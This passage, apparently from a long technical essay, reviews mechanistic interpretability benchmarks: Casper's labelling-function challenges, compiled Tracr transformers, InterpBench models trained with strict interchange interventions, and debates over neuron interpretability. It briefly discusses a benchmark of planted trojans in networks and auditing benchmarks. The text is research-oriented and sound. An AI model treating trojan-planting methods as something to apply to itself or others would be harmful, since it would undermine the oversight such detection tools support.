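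Casper was just as critical of two puzzles of his own, in which people tried to recover the rules used to label small networks' training data. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, he called them "completely toy" and wrote that future challenges and benchmarks should not be. A commenter thought this went too far, because toy problems are cheap and open to more people, and they let researchers work on one difficulty at a time. New methods often perform poorly at first, so nobody would spend much money trying them on a large model. Researchers can later discard methods that work only on toy problems.

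Casper replied by pointing to his earlier argument that toy problems, selective choice of tasks and a lack of scalability had made the field relatively unproductive. He did not want to get rid of toy problems altogether. In the same write-up he hoped that interest in Tracr would continue, and he had said earlier that exploratory work was worth doing but should not make up most of the field's effort. Sharkey and colleagues similarly warn that focusing on small models can reward methods that fail in settings that matter for safety, and they recommend pursuing scientific and practical goals in parallel.

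The commenter is right that toy problems let researchers try out ideas with little effort. But the plan to discard methods that don't scale works only if someone tests them on larger models, and Casper complained that researchers seldom did. Researchers might also discard good methods before trying them on large networks, because a method designed for the complications of those networks could look bad on a toy model that has none of them.

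### What a pass or a failure shows

Lindner and colleagues also regard success on compiled models as a minimum bar, because a tool may rely on the models' neat structure. For example, a tool that only reads individual dimensions would do well on compiled models but badly on a network with superposition. They suggest making the test harder by rotating the model's internal coordinates, which spreads each feature over many dimensions without changing what the model computes.

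Gupta and colleagues argue that if a tool cannot recover accurate circuits from InterpBench's small models, it will not give faithful results on the most advanced language models. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark that trains simple decision rules into language models, similarly argues that methods that struggle in such a favourable setting are unlikely to succeed at real auditing.

This reasoning holds only if the test model is easier for the tool in every way that matters, and a small model may not be. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that some methods might rely on properties of real models that compiled ones lack. Sparse autoencoders are a likely example, because their purpose is to separate large numbers of overlapping features. Gupta and colleagues did not test them on InterpBench, since its models have too few features for the results to mean much.

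Some tools may also score poorly on InterpBench because of how its models were trained. Gupta and colleagues found that the models had very small gradients, possibly because they were trained until they matched the intended circuits perfectly. The researchers suggest that this could explain why some methods that depend on gradients did poorly. If so, those methods might do better on ordinary models. However, a third method that uses gradients in a different way did well, so the explanation is uncertain.

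Casper and colleagues doubt that failing their benchmark is strong evidence that a tool has no value, because the benchmark is small and the results may depend on how they designed the survey. A useful tool might well fail for either reason. They also point out that trojans may be much easier to find than real bugs, because planting one tends to create a strong association between the trigger and the output. But that would make failure stronger evidence against a tool, because a tool that misses trojans would be less likely to find real bugs. It would also make success less impressive.

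How much a result should change someone's mind depends on how often useful and useless tools would each get that result. Bayes' rule gives the exact relationship:

odds that the tool is useful after the result = odds before × P(result | useful) / P(result | useless).

Suppose that 20 out of 100 tools would help people understand real networks, so each tool has a 20 per cent chance of being useful before any test. All the numbers in this table are invented.

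| Test | Useful tools that pass | Useless tools that pass | Chance a tool is useful if it passes | Chance a tool is useful if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test | 18 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 31% | 5% |
| Easy test, but half the useful tools need structure it lacks | 9 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 18% | 22% |
| Hard test | 8 of 20 | 2 of 80 | 80% | 13% |
| Hard test, after developers have tuned their tools to it | 16 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 40% | 7% |

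The easy test works as Lindner's group and Gupta's group intend. Most tools that pass are still useless (40 of 58), but a tool that fails is very unlikely to be useful. If ten of the useful tools need something only real networks have, such as superposition, and so always fail, the test becomes practically worthless. A tool that fails is then slightly more likely to be useful than one that passes.

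Passing the hard test is strong evidence that a tool is useful, but failing it means little because most useful tools fail too. This is closer to how Casper and colleagues regard their own benchmark. The last row shows what can happen when developers treat the test as a scoreboard and adjust their tools until they pass. Some of the adjustments work only on the test, so more tools pass, but the chance that a passing tool is useful drops from 80 to 40 per cent.

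Real benchmarks don't come with these numbers. Researchers can roughly estimate how often useless tools pass by including controls, such as the edge detector and random guessing in the trojan benchmark. Estimating how often useful tools pass is much harder because it requires tools already known to be useful on real networks. Finding out why a tool failed can help, as it did with the microprocessor. A failure caused by tiny gradients should count for less than a failure on a model that had everything the tool needed.

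The value of these benchmarks therefore depends on several empirical questions. Does a network trained on a known function actually compute that function? How much do compiled mechanisms differ from learned ones? Can researchers use known circuits to tell which circuit-discovery methods are better, or does the ranking change with the model? Are tools that find planted behaviours also good at finding faults that nobody planted?

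## Whether a network trained on a known function computes that function

In February 2023, Casper posted two small trained networks online and challenged readers to recover the functions he had used to label their training data. To win, entrants had to send him the function as a short program, with an explanation of how the network worked and evidence for it. He had complained that researchers chose problems their methods could already solve, so he chose these functions himself, kept them secret and made them awkward. Neither network had learned its function perfectly. Casper expected some readers to call this unfair, but he thought real networks seldom learn a neat program either.

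Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both challenges by the end of May, spending about 24 working hours on each before their final tests. Casper had expected the challenges to take longer to solve, and several other people who tried them got stuck. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found the labelling function in the first network but concluded that the second network had never learned the function used to label its data.

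### An image classifier with one reference picture

The first network classified pictures from MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. Casper labelled each picture by its distance from one reference picture, a handwritten 1, regardless of which digit it showed. The distance is the sum of the differences in brightness at every pixel. Pictures at a medium distance were labelled 0, and those very close or very far away were labelled 1. The network labelled 95.6 per cent of test pictures correctly.

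Heimersheim and Hobbhahn studied the 200 neurons in the penultimate layer using feature visualisation, which was very informative here, although it had worked badly on the inner neurons of the trojaned network. Many neurons responded to a bright 1 on a dark background, and others to a dark 1 on a bright background. They counted 48 "detectors" of the first kind and 31 "anti-detectors" of the second, and found that the other 121 neurons did nothing useful. The network answered 1 if either group responded strongly enough, and 0 otherwise.

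Some algebra shows why this mechanism fits the labelling function so well. Let *c*ᵢ be the brightness of pixel *i* in the reference picture and *x*ᵢ its brightness in the picture to be labelled, both from 0 to 1. If every reference pixel is either fully black or fully white, then

Σ|*x*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ| = Σ*c*ᵢ − 2 Σ*x*ᵢ(*c*ᵢ − ½).

The first sum on the right is the same for every picture, so the distance depends only on the second, a weighted sum of the picture's pixels, which a network can easily compute. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn proposed a rule based on this weighted sum. The rule matched the network's labels on 96.2 per cent of pictures, and Casper confirmed that they had found his function.

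They also disabled each group of neurons by holding it at its lowest activation. Disabling the detectors reduced the network's accuracy to chance on pictures that resembled the 1 but barely changed it on pictures that resembled the 1's negative. Disabling the anti-detectors had the opposite effect.

### Testing an explanation by causal scrubbing

Their most rigorous test was causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). It relies on the fact that any explanation of a network implies that some of its internal values are interchangeable. Suppose a network takes three numbers and reports whether the first or the second is greater than 3. Someone claims that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and the third doesn't matter. If that's right, when the network runs on (5, 6, 7), a tester should be able to replace A's activation with the one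 from (8, 0, 4) without changing the output, because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. The tester should also be able to replace anything that depends only on the third number with its value on any other input.

Causal scrubbing makes all the replacements the explanation allows, at random and at the same time, and measures how well the network still performs. A large drop means the explanation leaves out or misdescribes something important. The replacement values come from real inputs because setting activations to zero, a common alternative, can put a network into a state it doesn't normally enter. This happened to Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, whose anti-detectors normally had values below zero, so setting them to zero made the network label almost every picture 1.

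Their explanation of the image classifier allowed them to replace a neuron's activation with its activation on another picture. For a useless neuron, they could use any picture. For a detector that should be inactive, they could use any picture that should not set it off, and for an active detector, a picture with a similar score. With all these replacements, 93 to 94 per cent of the network's labels stayed the same. Random labels would have matched about half the time, because the two labels are about equally common.

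A good causal scrubbing score doesn't prove that an explanation is right. Redwood Research warn that the method can fail to reject a false or incomplete explanation, and can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. Intermediate scores are also hard to interpret. Redwood's explanation of a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance preserved 72 per cent of the model's performance when they tested all their claims together. One of the method's inventors later admitted to being unsure what such numbers meant, but would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored around 95 per cent.

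Casper called the first challenge a clear win for this kind of research. His one regret was publishing the reference picture as a hint, because it allowed someone to find the labelling function by playing with the network, without looking inside it. He was confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without the hint.

### A transformer that learned the shapes

The second network was a one-layer transformer that took two whole numbers, *x* and *y*, from 0 to 112 and answered 0 or 1. There are 12,769 such pairs, and Casper trained it on half of them. Casper's labelling function keeps a score, which starts at zero and changes in four steps:

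1. Add 3 if *x*² < 200√*y*.
2. Subtract 2 if *y*² < 600√*x*.
3. Round *x*^1.5 down to a whole number, divide it by 8, and add the remainder minus 5.
4. Add 5.5 if *x* + *y* < 133 and the score is now below −3.

The label is 0 if the final score is negative and 1 otherwise. The third step depends only on *x* but varies erratically from one value to the next, so neighbouring values of *x* can have different labels.

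| *x* | Added in step 3 | Values of *y* with label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | −1 | 65 to 112 |
| 41 | +1 | 62 to 112 |
| 42 | −5 | 63 to 77 |

The transformer labelled 98.6 per cent of all pairs correctly, so someone who knew the function might assume that it calculated powers and remainders. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, which Heimersheim published as StefanHex on 25 May 2023, gives a very different account.

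He and Hobbhahn first replaced each attention head's pattern, which normally varies with the input, with its average over all the pairs. The network still labelled 92.7 per cent of pairs correctly, so they concluded that attention was doing little of interest. With attention fixed, the residual stream at the last position is a constant plus one contribution from *x* and one from *y*. Only two of its directions mattered much for the answer. Each acts as a filter, and the network answers 1 when the pair passes both:

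*a*₁(*x*) + *b*₁(*y*) > *t*₁ and *a*₂(*x*) + *b*₂(*y*) > *t*₂.

Here *a*₁, *b*₁, *a*₂ and *b*₂ are lists of learned numbers, with one entry for each possible input, and *t*₁ and *t*₂ are thresholds. The MLP layer does little more than compute the "and". Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found no equations in the network. They say it memorised the shapes of the two regions in compressed form, then filled in the pairs missing from its training data. The four lists alone reproduced 91.5 per cent of the full network's labels.

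They then applied causal scrubbing to the network with its attention working normally. They randomised 126 of the residual stream's 128 directions, and in each of the other two they swapped values that were on the same side of the threshold. If a pair failed one filter, they let the other filter take any value, since the answer should be 0 regardless. About 94 per cent of the labels stayed the same. The test started from the residual stream after the attention layer, so it supports their account of the filters and the "and", but not their view that attention did almost nothing.

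Heimersheim and Hobbhahn argued that nobody could realistically recover Casper's program from these weights, because the network had not learned it. Many other programs would give almost the same labels, and the weights contain no evidence for Casper's program over those others.

### Two readings of the second solution

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn saw this as a success because they had worked out most of what the model did, which was what they wanted from interpretability. They didn't think knowing the labelling function would help anyone predict the model's behaviour. The results don't quite support that last point, since Casper's function matches the network's labels on 98.6 per cent of pairs, more than the four lists do. The filters are more useful for predicting the effect of changing the network's internals, because the labelling function gives no information about that.

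Casper agreed that the result was not a general defeat for the field, and declared the challenge solved "with an asterisk". He could have insisted that the program be recovered, since one of his aims had been to show how hard that was, but he thought the solution was too good to reject. He also considered it a counterexample to the hope that networks learn compact programs, which he called program induction. He thought researchers had come to expect this because they studied convenient problems, such as modular addition. If networks mostly interpolate between training examples, there may be no neat algorithm to find. Researchers might also understand a network thoroughly without learning anything useful about the subject it was trained on.

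The transformer is good evidence that networks don't always learn programs, but weak evidence about how often they do. Casper's function is full of arbitrary constants, and the network was trained on half of all possible inputs, so it had little need to learn a general rule. The image classifier learned something very close to its labelling function, and Huang and colleagues recovered simple programs from some small transformers.

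### A rival account of the same transformer

Casper still wanted to know why the transformer made its mistakes near the curved boundaries between the two labels when it had learned the irregular changes from one *x* to the next so well. Rick Goldstein offered an answer that summer in *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2* (2023). He also disputed the claim that the network had no coherent algorithm. For any fixed *x*, the labels follow one of six patterns as *y* increases, such as all 0, or 0 then 1 then 0. Goldstein proposed that the network learns which pattern belongs to each *x* and roughly where the label changes.

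He found MLP neurons that seemed to do parts of this job, for example by pushing the answer towards 0 for large values of *y*. The summed contributions of four neurons, which he had picked from the layer's 1,024, matched the network's answer on 98.7 per cent of pairs. He also found that attention mattered more than the first solution had suggested. Fixing all eight heads at their averages gave 92.9 per cent agreement with the original network, but leaving head 2 free raised this to 97.1 per cent, and leaving heads 2 and 4 free raised it to 98.9 per cent. Goldstein suspected that head 2 passes on an imprecise value of *y*, which would explain the mistakes near the boundaries.

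In *Embedding and Transformer Synthesis*, Goldstein (2023) checked that his algorithm could work by setting the weights of a one-layer transformer by hand so that it reproduced Casper's function exactly. This proves that such a transformer can compute the function, but not that the trained one computes it the same way. He then trained a simple probe on each network to predict its answers from the residual stream after attention. The probe was right 85.2 per cent of the time for the trained network and 75.5 per cent for his own, which made him slightly less confident in his account. For an altered version of his network, the probe reached 84 per cent.

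Goldstein wrote that if his account was right and the earlier one wrong, then causal scrubbing had failed to catch a wrong explanation. But his evidence about attention doesn't contradict the scrubbing result, which concerned only what happened after attention. The two accounts may be compatible. Goldstein later suggested that the network could have learned coherent patterns and still interpolate to find where each label changes. Casper found Goldstein's case compelling too, and remarked on how differently the two accounts described the same process.

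A network trained on a known function may have no single correct explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. One network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They tested each explanation with interchange interventions, swapping internal values between runs and checking whether the output changed as the explanation predicted. Two different algorithms for XOR passed perfectly, each at several places in the network. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could stop requiring a unique explanation and require only that an explanation help people predict or control the network. That would be enough for many engineering purposes, but a benchmark would then have no single answer to grade against.

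### Different mechanisms with the same answers

The problem would remain even if the network were perfectly accurate. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add two numbers modulo 59. The networks they compared in most detail arranged the numbers in a circle, like the hours on a clock face, but used the circle differently.

One type of network adds the angles of the two numbers, as an hour hand does when it moves on from 10 by three hours and reaches 1. Zhong and colleagues call this the Clock algorithm. If *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers, its score for a possible answer *c* to *a* + *b* is

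cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

which is highest for the right answer. The other type uses the Pizza algorithm, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers and works out which slice of the circle it lies in. Its score is

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The extra factor shrinks towards zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, which isn't in any slice. A network can compensate by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders. One of the Pizza networks got 32.8 per cent of sums right with a single circle and 91.4 per cent with three.

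Small changes to a network's settings or starting weights could change which algorithm it learned. A standard one-layer transformer learned the Clock algorithm, while one with constant attention learned the Pizza algorithm. Someone who knew the task and found the circle could easily have assumed that both used the Clock.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, found differences between networks with even more in common. They trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a sequence had contained an odd number of 1s so far, and all reached 100 per cent accuracy. They then looked for the smallest group of hidden units that carried this information, counting a group only if interchange interventions on it succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. These counts depend on the threshold,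 and networks with different counts could still use the same method.

Some of the variety in learned mechanisms may be superficial. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that structurally different circuits in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters can implement identical functions. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that networks with different low-level mechanisms for modular addition share one abstract algorithm. A benchmark would have to specify how detailed an explanation should be before anyone could decide whether two answers agree.

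### What to count as the right answer

Under a strict reading of its original rules, Casper's second challenge would have rejected Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's solution because it did not supply the program. But a benchmark that asked only for the labelling function would have given full marks to the person who found the first challenge's function without looking inside the network. Knowing the training task gives researchers ground truth about the intended behaviour, but they need separate evidence from inside the network to establish the mechanism it learned. Further training can change how even a compiled transformer stores its variables, as happened with the compressed sorting model.

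Networks trained on simple tasks can be very hard to explain. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) collects models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. The largest that ARC believe they more or less understand has 32 parameters. Another, with 432, correctly gives the position of the second-largest of ten numbers 95.3 per cent of the time. The researchers worked out roughly what five of its 16 hidden neurons do, and used the idea to hand-build a larger network that is right 99 per cent of the time. But they couldn't match most of the trained neurons to those in their design. ARC set an unusually high standard, since they want to calculate a model's accuracy from its weights at least as efficiently as by testing it on random inputs.

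Later puzzles differ in what entrants must submit. Acelas's *capture the flag mechanistic interpretability challenges* requires either a labelling function or a set of weights, which software scores against a held-out test set. This scoring is quick and objective, but it only measures whether an entrant has recovered the behaviour. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* instead requires the algorithm that a small network has learned for tasks such as counting the distinct symbols among ten tokens. That is the right requirement for a test of mechanistic explanations, but knowing the training task doesn't establish which algorithm the network learned.

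## How compiled mechanisms differ from learned ones

A compiled transformer avoids this uncertainty because its weights implement a known program. But those weights differ greatly from trained weights, and each difference could cause a tool to give wrong results. Researchers have tried to reduce these differences by compressing compiled models, training networks to follow a known circuit, and restricting networks during training so that they can be converted exactly into programs.

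### What could mislead a tool

Gupta and colleagues point out that most of a compiled transformer's weights and activations are zero. A tool could therefore find the circuit just by listing the components with nonzero output. For `frac_prevs`, this rule would correctly pick out the first MLP layer and the second attention layer. In a trained network, nearly every component has nonzero output, so the same rule would return nearly the whole network.

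The compiler also gives each variable its own dimensions. Rotating the model's coordinates stops tools that read one dimension at a time from working, but the variables still don't overlap. In a network with superposition, features do overlap, and this also affects the connections between components. To check whether an early component influences a later one, a researcher can multiply the direction the first writes to by the direction the second reads from. In a compiled model, the product is zero unless the program passes a value between them, but in a trained network, overlapping directions can make it large even for components that are never active together.

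In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study connections of this kind that are irrelevant to a model's behaviour or harm it. They argue that finding perfect features would not remove the problem, because the features would still have to pass through a residual stream with few dimensions. A tool that reads connections directly from the weights could therefore be exact on a compiled model but report many meaningless connections in a trained one.

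Attention in compiled models is almost all or nothing, which might make them harder for tools that use gradients. If *A* is the attention weight on a position, a small change in that position's score changes *A* at a rate of

*A*(1 − *A*),

which is close to zero when *A* is close to 0 or 1. The second attention head in `sort_unique` puts all but about 2 × 10⁻²² of its weight on a single token. A gradient method would find that the target positions, which determine the token this head selects, have practically no effect on the output. In fact, changing them would ruin the sort.

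Compiled models also lack layer normalisation, so the input to the output step is a plain sum of the layers' outputs. A tool can split that sum exactly into one contribution per layer. Layer normalisation rescales the activations at each position according to how widely they vary, which makes the effect of one contribution depend on the size of all the others. A method that treats contributions as independent would therefore be exact on a compiled model but only approximate on most trained ones.

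Finally, each compiled model does one task. Every active component belongs to that task's circuit, so a tool never has to separate the circuit from unrelated components. A language model predicting the next word handles many subtasks at once, and the same component may contribute to several of them.

### Readable neurons and a crowded residual stream

Lindner and colleagues say their compiler is unrealistic in lining features up with the model's coordinates. In 2023, it was common to think that learned features don't line up this way. That year, a project that Nick Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. But in October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues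 at the interpretability company Goodfire counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. They estimated that roughly 90 per cent of these halves have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

Others have reached similar conclusions by different methods. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them respond. One neuron in a Llama model responds to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. These seem unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" to the output in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu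 and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do.

These findings concern hidden neurons inside MLP layers, while Tracr's named dimensions are in the residual stream, so the findings don't show that Tracr's tidy features are realistic. As Shone and Dunlap explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), a neuron multiplies its activation by one fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream. Suppose a transformer has six layers with 256 neurons each and a 64-dimensional residual stream. Its 1,536 neurons can't each have a separate dimension, so their vectors have to overlap even if every neuron has only one function.

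Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects typical language models to compress features in the residual stream, where the need is greater, but not in their neurons, because compression everywhere would cause too much interference. If she is right, Tracr's hidden neurons are more realistic than they once seemed, since the neurons in its lookup tables each respond to a single pair of values, but its residual stream is still unrealistic.

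Learned circuits can also be large even when their neurons are readable. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in another Qwen model raised its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), allowed the same rise in error and measured how many neurons 23 models needed for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The reply does not yet test Cammarata's 90 per cent estimate. Even so, a mechanism spread over thousands of neurons is a very different target from `frac_prevs`, which uses one MLP layer and one attention head.

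### Compressing a compiled model

Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by forcing the variables to share dimensions. They squeezed a compiled residual stream with *D* dimensions into a smaller one with *d*. A matrix *W*, with *D* rows and *d* columns, gives every original dimension *p* a direction **w**ₚ in the smaller space. When a layer writes the value *v*ₚ, the compressed model adds *v*ₚ**w**ₚ to its residual stream. When a later layer reads dimension *q*, it receives

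Σₚ *v*ₚ(**w**ₚ · **w**_q).

If all the directions were perpendicular and of length 1, this would return exactly *v*_q. But *D* directions can't all be perpendicular in fewer than *D* dimensions, so some of the returned values include parts of others.

The researchers used the same *W* at every layer, froze all the other weights, and trained *W* by gradient descent. They minimised the average of

*L*_out + *L*_layer.

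The first term measures how far the compressed model's outputs are from the original's. The second is meant to keep the mechanism the same. It adds up the squared differences between the two models' activations at every layer:

*L*_layer = Σᵢ (*h*ᵢ − *ĥ*ᵢ)²,

where *h*ᵢ is the original output of layer *i* and *ĥ*ᵢ is the compressed model's.

For `frac_prevs`, the compressed model did the task essentially as well as the original with 6 dimensions instead of 14, but it got worse below 6. With 8 dimensions, the variables that matter, `tokens:x`, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, mostly had their own dimensions, though the first two shared some space because they hold nearly the same information. *W* discarded the dimensions for "a", "b" and "c", which the program never needs to tell apart. The position codes overlapped with one another, but this does less harm than it would for other variables because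 a token has only one position, so the codes are never active together. Principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps whatever varies most, did not single out the variables the task needs.

Compression worked less well on `sort_unique`. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The researchers traced the mismatch to how the compressed model stores target positions, which it seems to have switched to representing as single numbers. This happened even though *L*_layer penalised such changes and they trained only *W*.

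Lindner and colleagues called the loss of an exact answer key a setback, but also an opportunity to learn which representations networks tend to use. Training more of the weights or using a different *W* at each layer might have produced more realistic models, but would have allowed them to depart further from the program. Gupta and colleagues add that compression does not change the model's structure, so components that did nothing before still do nothing afterwards.

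### Training a network to follow a known circuit

Gupta and colleagues instead started with an untrained transformer and trained all of its weights, using the compiled model only as a guide. They built on interchange intervention training (IIT), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022. IIT assigns each step of a known circuit to a component of the new network. During training, it replaces a step's value in the circuit with its value on another input, makes the same swap in the matching component of the network, and penalises the network if the two outputs differ.

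For example, suppose that one MLP layer is supposed to compute `is_x`. The program runs on "xacx", but with the `is_x` values from "aacx", which are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Its output changes from 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 to 0, 0, 0, 1/4. The network should give the same new output when it runs on "xacx" with that MLP layer's activations from "aacx". In general, if *b* is the base input, *s* is the source of the replacement, *V* is a step of the circuit *H*, and Π(*V*) is the matching part of the network *N*, the loss compares

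IntInv(*H*, *b*, *s*, *V*) with IntInv(*N*, *b*, *s*, Π(*V*)),

where IntInv means the output after the swap. A separate loss for ordinary, unswapped runs keeps the network accurate at the task.

IIT has a loophole, because it never swaps the components that are supposed to be outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a circuit that computes 3*x* + 2 and a network with three nodes, only one of which should belong to the circuit. Suppose the network adds the three nodes' outputs, and training leaves node A computing 3*x* + 2, B computing *x*, and C computing −*x*. B and C cancel out, so the network is always right. The table shows what happens when it runs on *x* = 4, which should give 14, with one node's value taken from a run on *x* = 5.

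| Node swapped | Its value changes from | Network's output | What the circuit predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 to 17 | 17 | 17 |
| B | 4 to 5 | 15 | 14 |
| C | −4 to −5 | 13 | 14 |

IIT tests only the first row, and the network passes that test. A benchmark based on this network would penalize a tool for correctly reporting that B and C affect the output.

Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) adds a third loss to close the loophole. This loss penalises the network if swapping a component outside the circuit moves the output away from the correct answer for the base input. In the example, B and C would have to stop varying with *x*, but they could still contribute a constant. If A computed 3*x*, B always gave 2 and C always gave 0, the network would pass every swap, although part of the calculation would be outside the circuit.

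Gupta and colleagues used SIIT to train InterpBench's 86 semi-synthetic transformers. Eighty-five follow circuits that Tracr compiled from programs for tasks such as removing repeated tokens or flagging spam by its keywords. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs, and the other 59 came from TracrBench, an existing collection. The last model follows a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers had proposed for GPT-2. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", it should favour "Mary", the name that has appeared only once.

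The new transformers have up to four attention heads per layer, compared with one or two in most Tracr models, so that some heads can be outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues assigned each compiled head to a random head in the same layer. They trained the 16 Tracr-based models in their main evaluation until every swap in the validation data gave the right result. This usually took one to eight hours per model on a single GPU.

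They later changed the method for the other 69 models. The original version swapped one outside component at a time. If two outside components hold the same information, swapping only one may not change the output, because the network can use the other. The new version swaps each outside component with a probability of 50 per cent, so it sometimes swaps both.

### How realistic the trained models are

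To measure realism, Gupta and colleagues compared their models with "natural" transformers trained on the same tasks in the ordinary way. They compared the weights in one matrix of the `frac_prevs` models using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. They also ran ACDC, an automatic circuit-discovery method, at several levels of strictness. At each level, they replaced the activations of the components ACDC rejected with their averages and measured the remaining accuracy. A realistic model's accuracy should rise and fall with the natural model's, so they calculated the correlation between the two and averaged it over five tasks.

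| How the model was made | Difference in weights from natural model | Correlation with natural model |
|---|---|---|
| Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| IIT | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| SIIT | 0.16 | 0.80 |

Both training methods produced models much closer to natural ones than Tracr's. IIT scored slightly better than SIIT, perhaps because SIIT's extra constraint makes a network less natural, but Gupta and colleagues consider the difference too small to support a claim. The weight comparison covers only one task, and two networks can have the same spread of weights but very different mechanisms. The correlation is better evidence for a benchmark of circuit discovery, because it is based on how a circuit discovery method behaves on the models. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* also converts compiled transformers into ones with realistically distributed weights.

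The researchers then checked whether the models follow their circuits. Swapping a single component outside the circuit almost never changed the output. In 11 of the 16 main models, swapping any component inside the circuit always changed it. One exception was a model that returns its input. The measured effects of the components in its circuit range from 0 to 1, so at least one makes no detectable difference. A tool that left out this component would score lower for an arguably correct answer.

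Results were less favourable when Gupta and colleagues set single components outside the circuit to zero, which changed some of the outputs. In a model that tracks the balance of opening and closing brackets, zeroing any one of half of these components changed at least 75 per cent of the outputs. This could mean that part of the calculation happens outside the circuit. But the outputs may also change because zero is a value the component never normally takes, as with the anti-detectors in Casper's image classifier, or because zeroing removes a constant, which SIIT allows outside components to contribute. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many in the field consider this test unreliable.

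A gentler test, in which Gupta and colleagues replaced all the outside components with their averages at once, raises more doubt. The `frac_prevs` model got none of its answers within 0.05 of the original, 28.9 per cent within 0.1 and 84.1 per cent within 0.25. An error of 0.25 is large for a fraction between 0 and 1. Models that sort inputs into categories did better, keeping between 63 and 100 per cent of their accuracy. Replacing completely constant components with their averages would have changed nothing, so the outside components must vary in ways that single swaps mostly miss. Gupta and colleagues reply that changing so many components at once can put any network into an abnormal state, and that they would expect realistic models to have the same problem. Their later method, which swaps several components together, should reduce this variation, but the published test covers only models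 trained with the original method.

These models also have very small gradients, which may be another difference from natural models. Their answer key is less detailed than Tracr's. It records which heads and MLP layers belong to the circuit, but not how a head does its job or how the network encodes its variables, so a semi-synthetic `sort_unique` could store target positions as single numbers and the key would still be correct. The key is enough to test tools that look for circuits, but not to check whether a tool has described a variable's encoding correctly.

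Each InterpBench model performs only one task. Gupta and colleagues suggest giving each model many circuits, which would make it more like a language model and might create enough features for superposition. Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso had already worked on known circuits for polysemantic models, in which one component has several roles. The later InterpBench models use a training procedure they suggested.

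### Networks that convert into programs

InterpBench's models have fairly realistic weights, but a person or GPT-4 chose their algorithms. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) instead let training find the algorithm, but restricted the network so tightly that software could convert the trained network into an equivalent Python program.

Their networks keep every variable in separate dimensions, as Tracr's do. Each attention head has three switches that select the variables it uses as its query, key and value. It also has a table that matches every possible query value to exactly one key value. The head attends to the nearest position with the matching key, or to the first token if there is none, and copies the value from there. It always writes its result to new dimensions. If a network has *L* layers with *H* heads each, and every variable has *k* possible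 values, its residual stream ends up with

(2 + *LH*)*k*

dimensions, where the 2 stands for the token and its position. Three layers of four heads, with ten possible values, would need 140.

Gradient descent can't adjust a switch directly, because a switch has no halfway setting. Friedman and colleagues therefore trained a probability for each setting. At every step, they randomly sampled a slight blend of the settings, so that small changes in the probabilities had small effects on the loss. They reduced the blending during training and, at the end, kept the most probable setting of each switch and table.

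In one task, the network had to complete sequences such as "a 1 b 3 a" by giving the number that had followed the final letter earlier in the sequence. It learned to do this with two heads. The first copies each token to the next position, so the position of "1" receives "a" and the position of "3" receives "b". At the final "a", the second head attends to a position that has received an "a" and copies the "1" from there. This is an induction head, and the researchers could read it in the Python code without any interpretability tool.

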